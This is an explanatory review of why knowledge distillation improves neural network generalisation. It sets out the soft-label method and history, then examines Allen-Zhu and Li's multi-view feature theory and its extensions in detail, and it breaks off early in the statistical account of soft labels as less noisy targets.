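# Why distillation improves generalisation: the competing explanations and the evidence on what students learn

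## What distillation is and what has to be explained

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher first learns from examples with known answers. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's output on each example, sometimes training on the known answers as well. Engineers mostly use distillation to cut running costs, by replacing a teacher that is very large or an ensemble (the average of several separately trained networks) with a smaller student. But the student often also does better on new data than the same network trained directly on the known answers. This can happen even when the teacher is no larger than the student and learned from the same examples. The reason is still disputed. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large study of distillation in language models, mentions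 several explanations and finds no consensus on any of them.

### The method

Most of the theory concerns classification, where a network must pick one class from a fixed list. For each input the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are its logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Networks normally run at $T = 1$, and higher values flatten the probabilities. If a teacher's logits for a photograph of a dog are 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for car, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at temperature 1, and about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16 at temperature 4. The ranking is the same, but at temperature 4 cat and car have enough probability to matter in training.

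The true label for the photograph is (1, 0, 0). This is a hard label: all the probability sits on one class. The teacher's output is a soft label, which spreads probability over several. Training alone, the baseline for every claimed gain, means fitting the student to hard labels only. It minimises the cross-entropy $H(y, q) = -\sum_i y_i \log q_i$, which for a hard label $y$ is just the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the correct class. Distillation adds a second cross-entropy, with the teacher's soft label as the target:

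$$L = w\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-w)\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

The teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $T$ are $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$, and $w$, between 0 and 1, is the teacher weight. The student trains only on the true labels when $w = 0$ and only on the teacher's probabilities when $w = 1$. After training, it runs at temperature 1. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses this recipe and reports that the best results generally came from a much smaller weight on the hard labels than on the soft ones.

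The factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant when the temperature changes. Without it, the soft-label term's gradients would shrink roughly as $1/T^2$ as the temperature rises. Hinton and colleagues also showed that at very high temperatures, minimising the soft-label term amounts to minimising the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits, provided each set of logits averages zero.

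In the dog photograph example, the extra term changes how strongly training lowers the logit of each wrong class. Training changes each logit in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's probability. If an untrained student gives each class a probability of one third, the hard label lowers the cat and car logits equally. The soft label at temperature 4 lowers the car logit more than two and a half times as much as the cat logit, because the target for car (0.16) is further below one third than the target for cat (0.27).

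Papers define the mixing constant differently, so the same value can mean different teacher weights. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), α multiplies the true-label term, so $w = 1 - α$ and α = 0 means teacher labels only. In *Barnamala* (2026), a paper on recognising handwritten Devanagari script, α multiplies the teacher's term, so α = 0.7 means $w = 0.7$, whereas in Stanton and colleagues' notation it would mean $w = 0.3$. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review, leaves the true-label term at full strength and adds λ times the teacher's term. There λ can exceed 1, and the teacher weight is $λ/(1 + λ)$.

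### From model compression to language models

The idea of distillation is older than the term. In 1996 Breiman and Shang proposed approximating a collection of decision trees with a single tree. In 2006 Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil approximated a large ensemble with a neural network and called this model compression. They recorded the ensemble's scores on unlabelled data and trained one small network on those scores. Ba and Caruana report in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the small networks had a thousandth of the ensembles' parameters and were often just as accurate. In their own 2014 experiments, Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to match the logits of deep ones, and the shallow networks reached accuracies that they could not reach when trained on the original labels.

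Hinton and colleagues contributed the temperature, the word "distillation" and an idea about what information soft labels carry. A network given a photograph of a BMW may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than the probability it assigns "carrot". The hard label omits this information. The teacher's small probabilities also vary within a class, because one handwritten 2 looks a little like a 3 and another a little like a 7. *Dark knowledge*, the slides of a talk by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, gave this information its name.

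One of their experiments shows that a student can use the information in the teacher's small probabilities. They removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student then did badly on 3s, mostly because its bias term for that class was too low. After they raised this one number to the value that worked best on the test set, the student recognised 98.6% of the test 3s. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's labels for other digits. The experiment does not show that this information accounts for the gains distillation brings when no class is missing.

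Compression was the only motive for distillation until 2018, when Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained students with the same architecture as their teachers in *Born-Again Neural Networks*. The students usually outperformed their teachers. This set-up is now called self-distillation.

Distillation is now routine in building language models. In these models, the "classes" are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next, and the soft label is the teacher's probability for each one. Busbridge and colleagues list the Gemma and Gemini, Minitron and AFM families among the models that did better with distillation than with ordinary pretraining, though they also cite one report of the opposite result. Fang and colleagues describe variants in which the student learns from whole sequences or from the teacher's written reasoning. Researchers developed the explanations discussed here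 for the older practice of matching probabilities.

### Three facts, unequally puzzling

People who say that distillation works may have any of three findings in mind.

A small student gains from a large teacher. In Hinton and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when it also matched the soft labels of a larger network, which itself made 67. Much of this gain is easy to explain. The larger network had trained with strong regularisation (methods that keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data) and on copies of the digits shifted by a pixel or two. The small network had neither, so the teacher's labels passed on the benefit of training that the student never received. The lack of regularisation also makes 146 errors a weak baseline.

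A single network can recover much of an ensemble's advantage. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then distilled them into one student, which kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging the ten. The student was the same size as each of the ten, so its size cannot explain the improvement. A network of that size could represent a better function than training on hard labels had found.

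A student can outperform a teacher that has the same architecture and was trained on the same data. Furlanello and colleagues trained four DenseNet students on soft labels alone using CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and all four beat their teachers by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. This is hard to explain because the teacher has no more capacity or data than the student and is not an average of several models. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, stress that the procedure takes in no new information about the task, and Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning* calls the result "completely astonishing".

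The effect is modest and does not always appear. On the easier CIFAR-10 set, three of Furlanello and colleagues' eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. Stanton and colleagues saw no improvement when they distilled a small network into an identical one on handwritten digits. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) put the usual gain in test accuracy in earlier work at roughly 1% when the student has the full dataset.

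### Better than what?

"The student improved" can mean that it beat training alone or that it beat its teacher. In self-distillation the two comparisons are the same, because the teacher is the student's architecture trained alone. In other cases their results can differ. The small digit network above did far better than training alone but still fell short of its teacher. A student can also beat its teacher without beating training alone, as another of Furlanello and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100 shows. They trained one DenseNet design on the outputs of four Wide-ResNets of increasing size. Trained alone, that DenseNet had an error of 17.69%.

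| Teacher | Teacher's error | DenseNet student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-1 | 30.05% | 24.93% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 25.32% | 18.49% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 20.88% | 17.52% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 19.08% | 16.79% |

Every student beat its teacher, but the two students with the weakest teachers would have done better without a teacher, one by more than seven points. A student beating its teacher is therefore not, by itself, evidence that distillation helped.

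The two comparisons also differ in what an explanation must include. Stanton and colleagues point out that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it, so a student that beats its teacher must have failed to match it somewhere. A student can beat the same network trained without a teacher even if it copies its teacher exactly, provided the teacher is strong enough.

Even comparing distillation with training alone requires care. Lanzillotta and colleagues make the cleanest comparison by training two students with identical architectures and settings that differ only in their targets. The amount of training also matters, because a gain may disappear with more data or computation. Busbridge and colleagues found language-model students that beat their teachers, but concluded that distillation cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary training once both have enough data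 or computation.

### Four explanations

In 2014, Ba and Caruana listed possible reasons why distillation improves generalisation. The teacher might correct wrong labels, simplify patterns too intricate to learn from the available data, or convey its uncertainty about difficult cases. It might also remove the influence of facts that affected the original label but are absent from the input. They thought all of these could act as regularisation. Later theorists have developed four main accounts, some of which build on these ideas.

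The missing-features account holds that a network trained on hard labels learns only some of the patterns that identify a class, and that soft labels make the student learn others it would have missed (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020, *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*). According to the statistical account, a hard label is a single noisy draw from the true class probabilities, and a good teacher supplies a steadier estimate of those probabilities (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021, *A statistical perspective on distillation*). The regularisation account, which Mobahi and colleagues worked out mathematically, holds that refitting a model to its own predictions pulls it towards simpler functions, which reduces overfitting at first but causes underfitting if repeated too often. The optimisation account holds that soft labels bring the student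 to the same solution in fewer steps. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves this in two simplified settings.

These accounts overlap. Less noisy targets also make training steps less noisy, and Xie and colleagues' speed-up grows with the noise in the labels, so the statistical and optimisation accounts both start from less noisy targets but differ over their effects. Two of the mechanisms could also operate at once. But the accounts disagree on questions that experiments can address.

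The explanations differ on whether students learn features they would otherwise miss. Allen-Zhu and Li's account requires this, whereas Mobahi and colleagues derive their effect in kernel models, which only reweight features fixed in advance. They also differ on whether the content of the soft labels matters or only their softness. If softness is enough, label smoothing, which softens every hard label by the same fixed amount and needs no teacher, should work about as well, and dark knowledge would be irrelevant. A third difference concerns fidelity, meaning how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's. Closer copying should help if the gain comes from what the teacher has learned, but may hurt if it comes from regularisation. Finally, the optimisation account implies that a student trained alone will catch up if it trains for long enough. On the missing-features account, longer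 training should help little, because the student has already fitted its training examples and has almost nothing left to learn from them.

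## The missing-features account: Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a network trained alone on hard labels does worse than the same network trained by an ensemble because it fits the training data too easily. Once the network recognises the training images of a class by one feature, hard labels provide almost no training signal for learning a second. Soft labels from a teacher that has learned the second feature provide that signal. Lack of capacity cannot explain the difference in performance, since the two networks in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment were the same size. Nor is poor fit to the training data the reason, since image networks trained on hard labels typically classify every training example correctly.

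A feature, or view, is a pattern that is enough by itself to identify the class. A car's headlights, wheels and windows are all features. Most photographs of cars show several of them, but one taken from the front may show no wheels, and a network that has learned only wheels will fail to recognise the car.

### A thought experiment with four features

Allen-Zhu and Li begin with two classes and four features. Features $v_1$ and $v_2$ belong to class 1, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ to class 2. To make this concrete, let class 1 be cars, with headlights ($v_1$) and wheels ($v_2$), and let class 2 be cats, with eyes ($v_3$) and ears ($v_4$). Each input is a weighted sum of features plus random noise, and the car images come in these proportions:

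| Share of car images | Headlights | Wheels | One cat feature, eyes or ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The cat images mirror these. The 80% with both features are multi-view data and the other 20% are single-view data. The faint cat feature stands for a partial resemblance, such as headlights that look a little like a cat's eyes.

A network trained alone quickly learns one feature per class, such as wheels for cars and ears for cats. These features are enough to classify all the multi-view images and half of the single-view ones, which together make up 90% of the training set.

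Those images then almost stop contributing to training. With two classes, the gap between the target and the network's probability sets the size of the gradient. This gap is 0.27 when the correct logit leads by 1, 0.007 when it leads by 5, and 0.00005 when it leads by 10. Most of the car images still show headlights, but the gradient that could have made the network respond to them has nearly vanished.

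The remaining 10% of images lack the feature the network has learned for their class. The network could classify these images by learning headlights and eyes, but there are too few of them for it to do so. Instead, it memorises their random noise. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at 90% because a new photograph of a car without visible wheels has different noise.

The 80/20 split is only an illustration. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025), a paper on training networks to resist deliberately altered inputs, uses the same example with 60% multi-view data. By the same reasoning, a single network would then reach 80% test accuracy.

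### What the ensemble's soft labels add

The feature that a network picks depends on its random starting weights. In the thought experiment, each of a class's two features has a probability of one half. The probability that $L$ independently trained networks all pick the same one is $2 \times (1/2)^L$, so an ensemble covers both features of a class with probability

$$1 - 2^{1-L}.$$

This is 50% for two networks, 94% for five and 99.8% for ten. An ensemble that covers all four features can classify the single-view images as well as the others.

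A car image might show headlights, wheels and a faint trace of a cat's eyes. Every network in the ensemble gives "car" a score of about 1, because each has learned one of the two car features and both are present. About half of the networks recognise cats by their eyes and give "cat" a score of 0.1. The other half recognise cats by their ears and give it 0. The average (car, cat) score is (1, 0.05), which is proportional to (2, 0.1).

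A student that recognises cats only by their ears gives this image an output proportional to (2, 0). This matches the hard label perfectly, but the cat score is lower than the ensemble's. The student cannot fix this by raising its cat score equally for all cars, because the right increase depends on what each image contains. It has to learn to respond to the faint eyes. The same response then lets it identify a cat whose ears are out of sight but whose eyes appear at full strength.

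The student has therefore learned a cat feature from pictures of cars, much as Hinton and colleagues' student learned what a 3 looks like from labels on other digits. Dark knowledge here means something more specific than similarity between classes. The teacher's small probability for "cat" is useful because it rises and falls with a particular pattern in the image. If the soft labels gave every car the same small probability of being a cat, they would not direct the student to any pattern.

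### The data and the network in the formal theory

The theorems generalise this example to $k$ classes, where $k$ is large and each class $i$ has two features, $v_{i,1}$ and $v_{i,2}$. All $2k$ features are vectors of length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles) to one another.

An input consists of $P = k^2$ patches, comparable to the small squares into which one could cut an image. Each patch is a vector with a very large number of dimensions. Every input contains both features of its own class, at strengths that differ between multi-view and single-view data. Each feature of every other class appears with probability $s/k$, so an input contains about $2s$ features from other classes. A patch that carries feature $v$ has the form

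$$x_p = z_p v + \sum_{v'} \alpha_{p,v'} v' + \xi_p .$$

Here $z_p$ is the strength of the feature in that patch. The second term is feature noise, a tiny amount (at most $\gamma = k^{-1.5}$) of any feature in the model. The third term, $\xi_p$, is random Gaussian noise. Patches that carry no feature contain only the two kinds of noise. Adding up $z_p$ over the few patches that carry a feature gives that feature's total strength:

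| | Multi-view data | Single-view data |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the input's class | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| The other feature of its class | at least 1 | about $\rho$, for example $k^{-0.2}$ |
| Any feature of another class that is present | at most 0.4 | at most $\Gamma$, which shrinks slowly as $k$ grows |

A share $\mu$ of the data is single-view. The "missing" feature in these inputs is very weak rather than absent, which affects how the network memorises.

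Feature noise makes the task too hard for a simple linear classifier. Over all the patches it can add up to $\gamma P = k^{0.5}$, which is far greater than the signal of about 1. The network avoids the problem by nearly ignoring weak inputs. Its score for class $i$ is

$$F_i(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \widetilde{\mathrm{ReLU}}\big(\langle w_{i,r}, x_p\rangle\big),$$

where each class has $m$ neurons with trainable weights $w_{i,r}$. The angle brackets measure how far a neuron's weights point in the same direction as a patch. The function applied to that number is a smoothed version of the standard ReLU activation:

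$$\widetilde{\mathrm{ReLU}}(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 0 \\ \dfrac{z^q}{q\varrho^{q-1}} & 0 \le z \le \varrho \\ z - (1-\tfrac{1}{q})\varrho & z \ge \varrho \end{cases}$$

The main text uses $q = 4$. Above the small threshold $\varrho$, the response grows linearly. Below it, the response scales with the fourth power of the input, so feature noise spread over all the patches adds up to roughly $k^2 \times (k^{-1.5})^4 = k^{-4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

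The model is a two-layer convolutional network in which only the first layer is trained. Two neurons per class, one aligned with each feature, would be enough to classify the data correctly. The model has more than that, so any failure comes from training, not from a lack of capacity.

### How the starting weights choose a winner

At the start of training, a class's neurons point in random directions, and each of the two features overlaps slightly with some of them. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest overlap between a feature and any neuron of its class. Allen-Zhu and Li show that a small overlap grows at a rate that depends on its own size. In continuous time the growth is roughly

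$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = c\,S\,\Lambda^{q-1},$$

where $S$ measures how strongly the feature appears in the class's multi-view training data and $c$ is a constant. With $q = 4$, the rate of growth is proportional to the cube of the overlap, so a small lead widens quickly.

Suppose both features are equally strong in the data, and headlights start with an overlap of 1.1 units against 1 for wheels. Solving the equation gives $1/\Lambda(t)^2 = 1/\Lambda(0)^2 - 2cSt$. For headlights, the right-hand side reaches zero when $2cSt = 1/1.21$, so the overlap grows without limit as that time approaches, while the overlap for wheels reaches only 2.4 units. In the real network, the headlights overlap grows more slowly once it passes the threshold $\varrho$, but by then the network classifies the multi-view images confidently and their gradient fades for both features. The wheels overlap therefore stays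 close to its initial size, which is of order $1/\sqrt{k}$.

The set of winners, one per class in nearly all classes, is what Allen-Zhu and Li call the "lottery winning" set. Feature $a$ of a class belongs to it, and the class's other feature $b$ does not, if their starting overlaps satisfy

$$S_a^{1/(q-2)}\,\Lambda_a(0) \;\ge\; \Big(1 + \frac{1}{(\log m)^2}\Big)\, S_b^{1/(q-2)}\,\Lambda_b(0).$$

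The powers of $S$ adjust for one feature being stronger in the data, and the factor in brackets requires a clear lead. Close ties are rare when $k$ is large. Given the training data, the starting weights alone determine the outcome.

The network still has to fit the single-view images in which the feature it learned is very weak. Suppose it has learned headlights, and a training image shows wheels at full strength and headlights at strength $\rho$. The headlight neuron responds slightly to the faint headlights, so the gradient adds a little of that whole patch, including its random noise, to the neuron's weights. In a space with so many dimensions, random noise vectors are almost orthogonal, so the neuron can build up a strong response to this image's noise while barely changing its response to other images. Eventually the response to the noise is enough to produce the right answer, and the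 gradient from this image fades too.

The same image also pushes the network towards wheels, but much more weakly. With the paper's example settings ($\rho = k^{-0.2}$, starting overlaps of about $k^{-0.5}$ and $q = 4$), the gradient through the faint headlights scales as $\rho^3 = k^{-0.6}$, while that through neurons that barely overlap with wheels scales as $(k^{-0.5})^3 = k^{-1.5}$. The push towards memorisation is about $k^{0.9}$ times stronger, and each class has only about $k^{0.2}$ single-view images whose pushes towards wheels could add up. Memorisation therefore finishes before the network has learned anything about wheels.

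### The four theorems

All four theorems hold for sufficiently large $k$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $k$ grows. In each case the trained model classifies every training example correctly. They differ in the test error:

| Theorem | Model | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One network trained alone | between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$ |
| 2 | An ensemble of such networks | at most $0.001\mu$ |
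| 3 | One student distilled from the ensemble | at most $0.001\mu$ |
| 4 | One network distilled from one other network | at most $0.26\mu$ |

(The paper's introduction gives a looser figure of $0.01\mu$ for the ensemble and its student.) If a fifth of the data were single-view, as in the thought experiment, the errors would be about 10% for one network, at most 0.02% for the ensemble and its student, and at most 5.2% after self-distillation.

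Theorem 1 follows from the lottery. The network handles multi-view data well because at least one feature it has learned is always present. In half of the single-view data, the strong feature is the one the network has learned. In the other half, the learned feature has a strength of only about $\rho$, while features of other classes appear at up to $\Gamma$, which is much larger, so the network scores one of those classes higher and gets the label wrong. Because the theorem has a lower as well as an upper bound, it also rules out lucky starting weights. Some networks miss headlights and others miss wheels, but all have nearly the same accuracy. This fits the small spread in accuracy that Allen-Zhu and Li measured between image networks that differed only in their random seeds.

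The gain in Theorem 2 therefore comes from combining equally good networks that fail on different images, rather than from averaging away the errors of a few badly trained ones. The two features need not be equally strong. If wheels are stronger than headlights in the data, most networks will learn wheels, but each network still learns headlights instead with probability at least a fixed power of $1/m$. Because $m$ is itself only a power of $\log k$, an ensemble whose size is also a power of $\log k$ will include some networks that have learned the weaker feature.

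For Theorem 3, the student starts from new random weights and trains on the hard labels and the ensemble's outputs together. Its update at each step is

$$w_{i,r} \leftarrow w_{i,r} - \eta \nabla L(F) - \eta'\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big\{0,\; p_i^{\tau}(F,X) - p_i^{\tau}(G,X)\big\}\, \nabla F_i(X)\Big].$$

The student is $F$ and the ensemble is $G$. The first correction is ordinary training on hard labels with learning rate $\eta$. The second, with learning rate $\eta'$, raises the student's score for a class wherever its softened probability $p_i^{\tau}$ is lower than the ensemble's. To reach an error of $0.001\mu$, the student must have learned nearly all the features the ensemble covers, including those it would otherwise have missed because of its starting weights.

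### Self-distillation as the union of two feature sets

A single teacher has learned only half of the features, but it can still help a student of the same design because the two networks start from different random weights and will have missed different features.

In Theorem 4, networks $F$ and $G$ first train separately on the hard labels. $F$ then continues training to match $G$. For each class, the two networks are equally likely to have learned the same feature or different ones. If they learned different ones, $F$ keeps its own and learns the other from $G$. Afterwards $F$ has about $3k/2$ of the $2k$ features. It now misclassifies a single-view image only if both networks missed the feature that is strong in that image, which has a probability of $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. The error falls from $\mu/2$ to $\mu/4$, slightly below the theorem's bound of $0.26\mu$.

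Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as ensembling two networks and distilling the ensemble in a single step. The student adds its own features to the teacher's, so it can outperform the teacher without any new data. This explanation requires the two networks to start from different weights. If $F$ and $G$ were the same network, their outputs would agree and the update would be zero. In the account of Mobahi and colleagues, by contrast, a model changes by refitting to its own predictions and needs no second set of starting weights.

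In the theorem, the self-distillation student finishes training on the hard labels before it learns from the teacher, whereas the student usually starts learning from the teacher with new random weights. The proof relies on this order to guarantee that the student has a full set of its own features before the teacher's outputs influence it. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the two procedures gave almost the same accuracy on real images, so they may have chosen theirs for mathematical convenience.

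By the same counting, another round with a new student should bring in a third independent set of features and halve the error again, to $\mu/8$, but in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, repeating self-distillation added very little.

### What each assumption does

The theory assumes no label noise. An input's features determine its class, so the hard labels already equal the true class probabilities. A teacher's output of 95% car and 5% cat is a worse estimate of those probabilities than the hard label, but the student still benefits from it. The assumption excludes the statistical explanation from the model, which makes the missing-features mechanism easier to isolate. Less noisy targets may still matter on real data, where labels can be wrong or ambiguous.

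The basic version of Allen-Zhu and Li's model does not include weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, though they state that a small amount would not change the results. Distillation helps in this model even though there is no explicit regularisation for it to strengthen.

The theorems require the number of single-view training examples to fall within a certain range. Each class has at least a few, so the network trains on some images in which its missing feature is the only strong one. If there were many more, their combined gradient would be large enough for the network to learn that feature without distillation. In the paper's example settings, the limit is about $k^{1.2}$ single-view examples in total, and the multi-view examples outnumber them by a power of $k$. With $\mu$ held fixed, a large enough training set exceeds the limit, so the theorems do not guarantee a gain from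 distillation when data is unlimited. They also apply only when $\mu$ is very small, shrinking as a power of $1/k$. They can explain why distillation helps, but they do not predict gains as large as those measured on real images.

The activation power $q$ must be at least 3 for one feature's relative lead over the other to grow. With $q = 2$, the growth equation becomes $d\Lambda/dt = cS\Lambda$, and both overlaps grow exponentially at the same rate if the features are equally strong. A 10% lead would then stay at 10%, and the network would learn both features. The theory's central result therefore depends on the shape of the activation function near zero. The standard ReLU has no curved section there, and Allen-Zhu and Li justify the smoothed form on the grounds that it suppresses weak feature noise.

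Several further assumptions concern the way the student copies the teacher. The softened probabilities in the update come from applying the usual softmax to scaled and capped scores:

$$\min\Big(\tau F_i(X),\; \frac{1}{\tau}\Big), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{(\log k)^2}.$$

This amounts to a temperature of $1/\tau$ with a cap. All scores above $1/\tau^2$ count as equal, so the student does not have to match the teacher's exact confidence. Allen-Zhu and Li chose this truncation because it is easier to analyse than the usual softmax with a temperature.

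The update also raises the student's scores but never lowers them. This may make little difference when the teacher is an ensemble that covers every feature, but in self-distillation it protects what the student has already learned. Suppose that the student recognises cats by their eyes and the teacher by their ears. On a car image with faint cat's eyes, the student's cat score is positive and the teacher's is zero. An ordinary distillation loss would push the student's score down and weaken its response to eyes, the feature its teacher lacks. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would end with the teacher's error of $\mu/2$. Theorem 4 reaches $\mu/4$ with a loss that lets the student copy selectively. It does not establish that the ordinary loss would do the same.

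Theorem 3 sets the distillation learning rate $\eta'$ higher than $\eta$ by a factor that is a power of $k$. The teacher weight $w$ is therefore close to 1, so the teacher's outputs influence training much more than the hard labels do. This agrees with Hinton and colleagues' finding that a much smaller weight on the hard labels usually worked best.

Finally, self-distillation needs the two features of a class to appear at nearly the same strength in multi-view data, so that a network is about equally likely to learn either one. If a network learns one feature with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, two networks learn the same feature with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and the student's error is half of that, multiplied by $\mu$. At $p = 0.5$ the error is $0.25\mu$. At $p = 0.9$ it is $0.41\mu$, not far below the $0.5\mu$ of training alone, because the teacher has usually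 learned the same feature as the student. Allen-Zhu and Li note that they could instead assume a constant ratio between the strengths, and the gain would then depend on that ratio. Self-distillation should therefore help least where one feature of a class is much more prominent than the rest, though a large enough ensemble can still find the weaker one.

Allen-Zhu and Li treat some other simplifications as harmless. The features need only be nearly orthogonal, and a class can have more than two. They say that a version with few classes is also possible if each class has more features, in which case each network learns a subset of them. But the whole mechanism depends on some multi-view structure, and they found that ensembles brought almost no gain on artificial Gaussian data without it.

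### Extensions of the theory

If distillation works by passing on features, class probabilities should not be the only way to do it. He and Ozay (2022), in *Feature Kernel Distillation*, adapted the proof to a method in which the student never sees the teacher's class probabilities. It compares pairs of inputs instead. A network's last hidden layer turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and the inner product

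$$k(x, x') = \langle h(x), h(x') \rangle$$

measures how similar two inputs are to that network. Their student trains on the hard labels plus a penalty for every difference between its own similarities and the teacher's.

The mechanism is the same as before. If the teacher has learned headlights, it will give a high similarity to a car with visible headlights and a cat whose eyes look like headlights. A student that recognises cars only by their wheels will not. To reproduce the teacher's similarity it has to learn headlights. He and Ozay prove that with $E$ teachers the student's test error is at most

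$$\left(\frac{1}{2^{E+1}} + \epsilon\right)\mu,$$

where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes if there are enough classes. The exponent is $E + 1$ because the student adds its own features to those of its teachers. One teacher gives about $\mu/4$, in line with Theorem 4, and three give about $\mu/16$.

The formula can be compared with experiment more precisely than the original theorems can. By the same counting, an ensemble of $E$ networks has an error of $\mu/2^E$, so its student should always have half the ensemble's error. He and Ozay trained small image networks on CIFAR-100 with ensembles of one to eight teachers of the same architecture. The student outperformed a single teacher and matched an ensemble of two. With more teachers it kept improving, as the theory predicts, but fell further and further behind the ensemble, so a real student does not learn everything that a large ensemble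 contains. He and Ozay suggest that this may be because real images are more complex than multi-view data, because deep networks build features in layers, or because training on small batches matters.

Their method also works when teacher and student have different classes, which ordinary distillation cannot handle. A teacher trained on CIFAR-100 raised a student's accuracy on STL-10, a dataset with ten classes and only 5,000 labelled images, from 72.7% to 75.4%. The method also let the student train on STL-10's 100,000 unlabelled images, so part of this gain may come from the extra data. But the teacher had no probabilities for the student's classes, so its contribution must have come from which images it represented as similar.

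Other researchers have used the model to study ways of learning the missing features without a teacher. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022) proves again, for a related data model, that ordinary training learns just one feature in nearly all classes. It then shows that a network can learn both if it trains on averages of pairs of inputs, with their labels also averaged. Allen-Zhu and Li had suggested that random cropping might force a network to learn several views, since a crop can remove the feature it relies on. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) develops this idea from their result for a single network. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) applies the same data model to training with few labelled and many unlabelled images. If these methods and distillation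 all help a network learn the same missing features, a student that already trains with strong augmentation should gain less from a teacher.

Lei, Ji and Liu (2025), in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, apply the theory to detecting inputs that belong to none of the known classes. They model such inputs as noise plus faint features of known classes, the same kind of features that carry the dark knowledge in the original theory. A detector can then accept an input as known if the network's highest logit is large enough. Assuming that the network responds equally strongly to every feature it has learned, they show that a network trained alone wrongly rejects at most about half of the single-view inputs. For a network distilled from an ensemble, the share of known inputs that it wrongly rejects approaches zero. Missing features would thus make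 a network reject familiar objects as unknown, as well as misclassify them.

In real data, the features of a class are unlikely to be equally easy to learn. In the original model, multi-view examples contain every feature of their class, and which of two features a network learns is largely a matter of chance. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) proposes a related model in which some features are easier to learn than others and a multi-view example need not contain all of them. Networks with different starting weights would then tend to learn the same easy features and differ mainly in the hard ones. A single teacher would therefore have fewer new features to pass on to a student than the even odds in Theorem 4 imply.

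## The statistical account: soft labels as less noisy targets

Menon and colleagues start from inputs whose class is uncertain, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's model has no label noise. A small, blurred photograph might show a cat or a dog, and the pixels can give at best a probability for each, perhaps 70% cat and 30% dog. These are the photograph's Bayes class probabilities, written $p^*(x)$ for an input $x$. The dataset records only one label, in effect drawn at random from those probabilities. The label "dog" may be correct for the animal in the photograph, but it is a poor description of the probabilities.

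On this account, distillation helps when the teacher's soft label is a good estimate of $p^*(x)$.

### Why soft labels can be less noisy

A student should have a low expected loss on new data, a quantity called the risk:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p^*_y(x)\,\ell(y, f(x))\Big],$$

where $\ell(y, f(x))$ is the loss of the student $f$ on input $x$ when the label is $y$. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, so training minimises an average over $N$ examples. With hard labels, each example contributes the loss for the one label that came up. With Bayes probabilities as targets, it contributes the average loss over all the labels that could have come up, weighted by their probabilities. Both training averages have the same expected value, $R(f)$. They differ in how far they stray from it between one training set and another.

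The law of total variance splits the variation in the hard-label loss into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\ell] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[\ell \mid x]\big).$$

The variance of the loss on a single example has two parts. One arises because some inputs are harder than others, and the other because the label is sampled at random. Using the Bayes probabilities in place of the sampled label removes only the second part. Dividing each variance by $N$ gives the variance of the corresponding training average, so the average with Bayes probabilities never has the larger variance. The two variances are equal only if, at every input, the loss is the same for all the classes that could occur. This condition always holds at inputs where only one class could occur.

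Suppose the student gives the blurred photograph a 0.7 probability of being a cat, which is exactly right. Its log loss is 0.36 if the label is "cat" and 1.20 if the label is "dog". The mean is 0.61 and the variance is

$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times (1.20 - 0.36)^2 \approx 0.15.$$

With the soft label (0.7, 0.3), the loss is always 0.61, so its variance is 0. A student trained once on this photograph with a hard label has a 30% chance of getting the less likely label. A Bayes soft label gives the cat probability exactly, whereas averaging ten independent hard labels would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.14.

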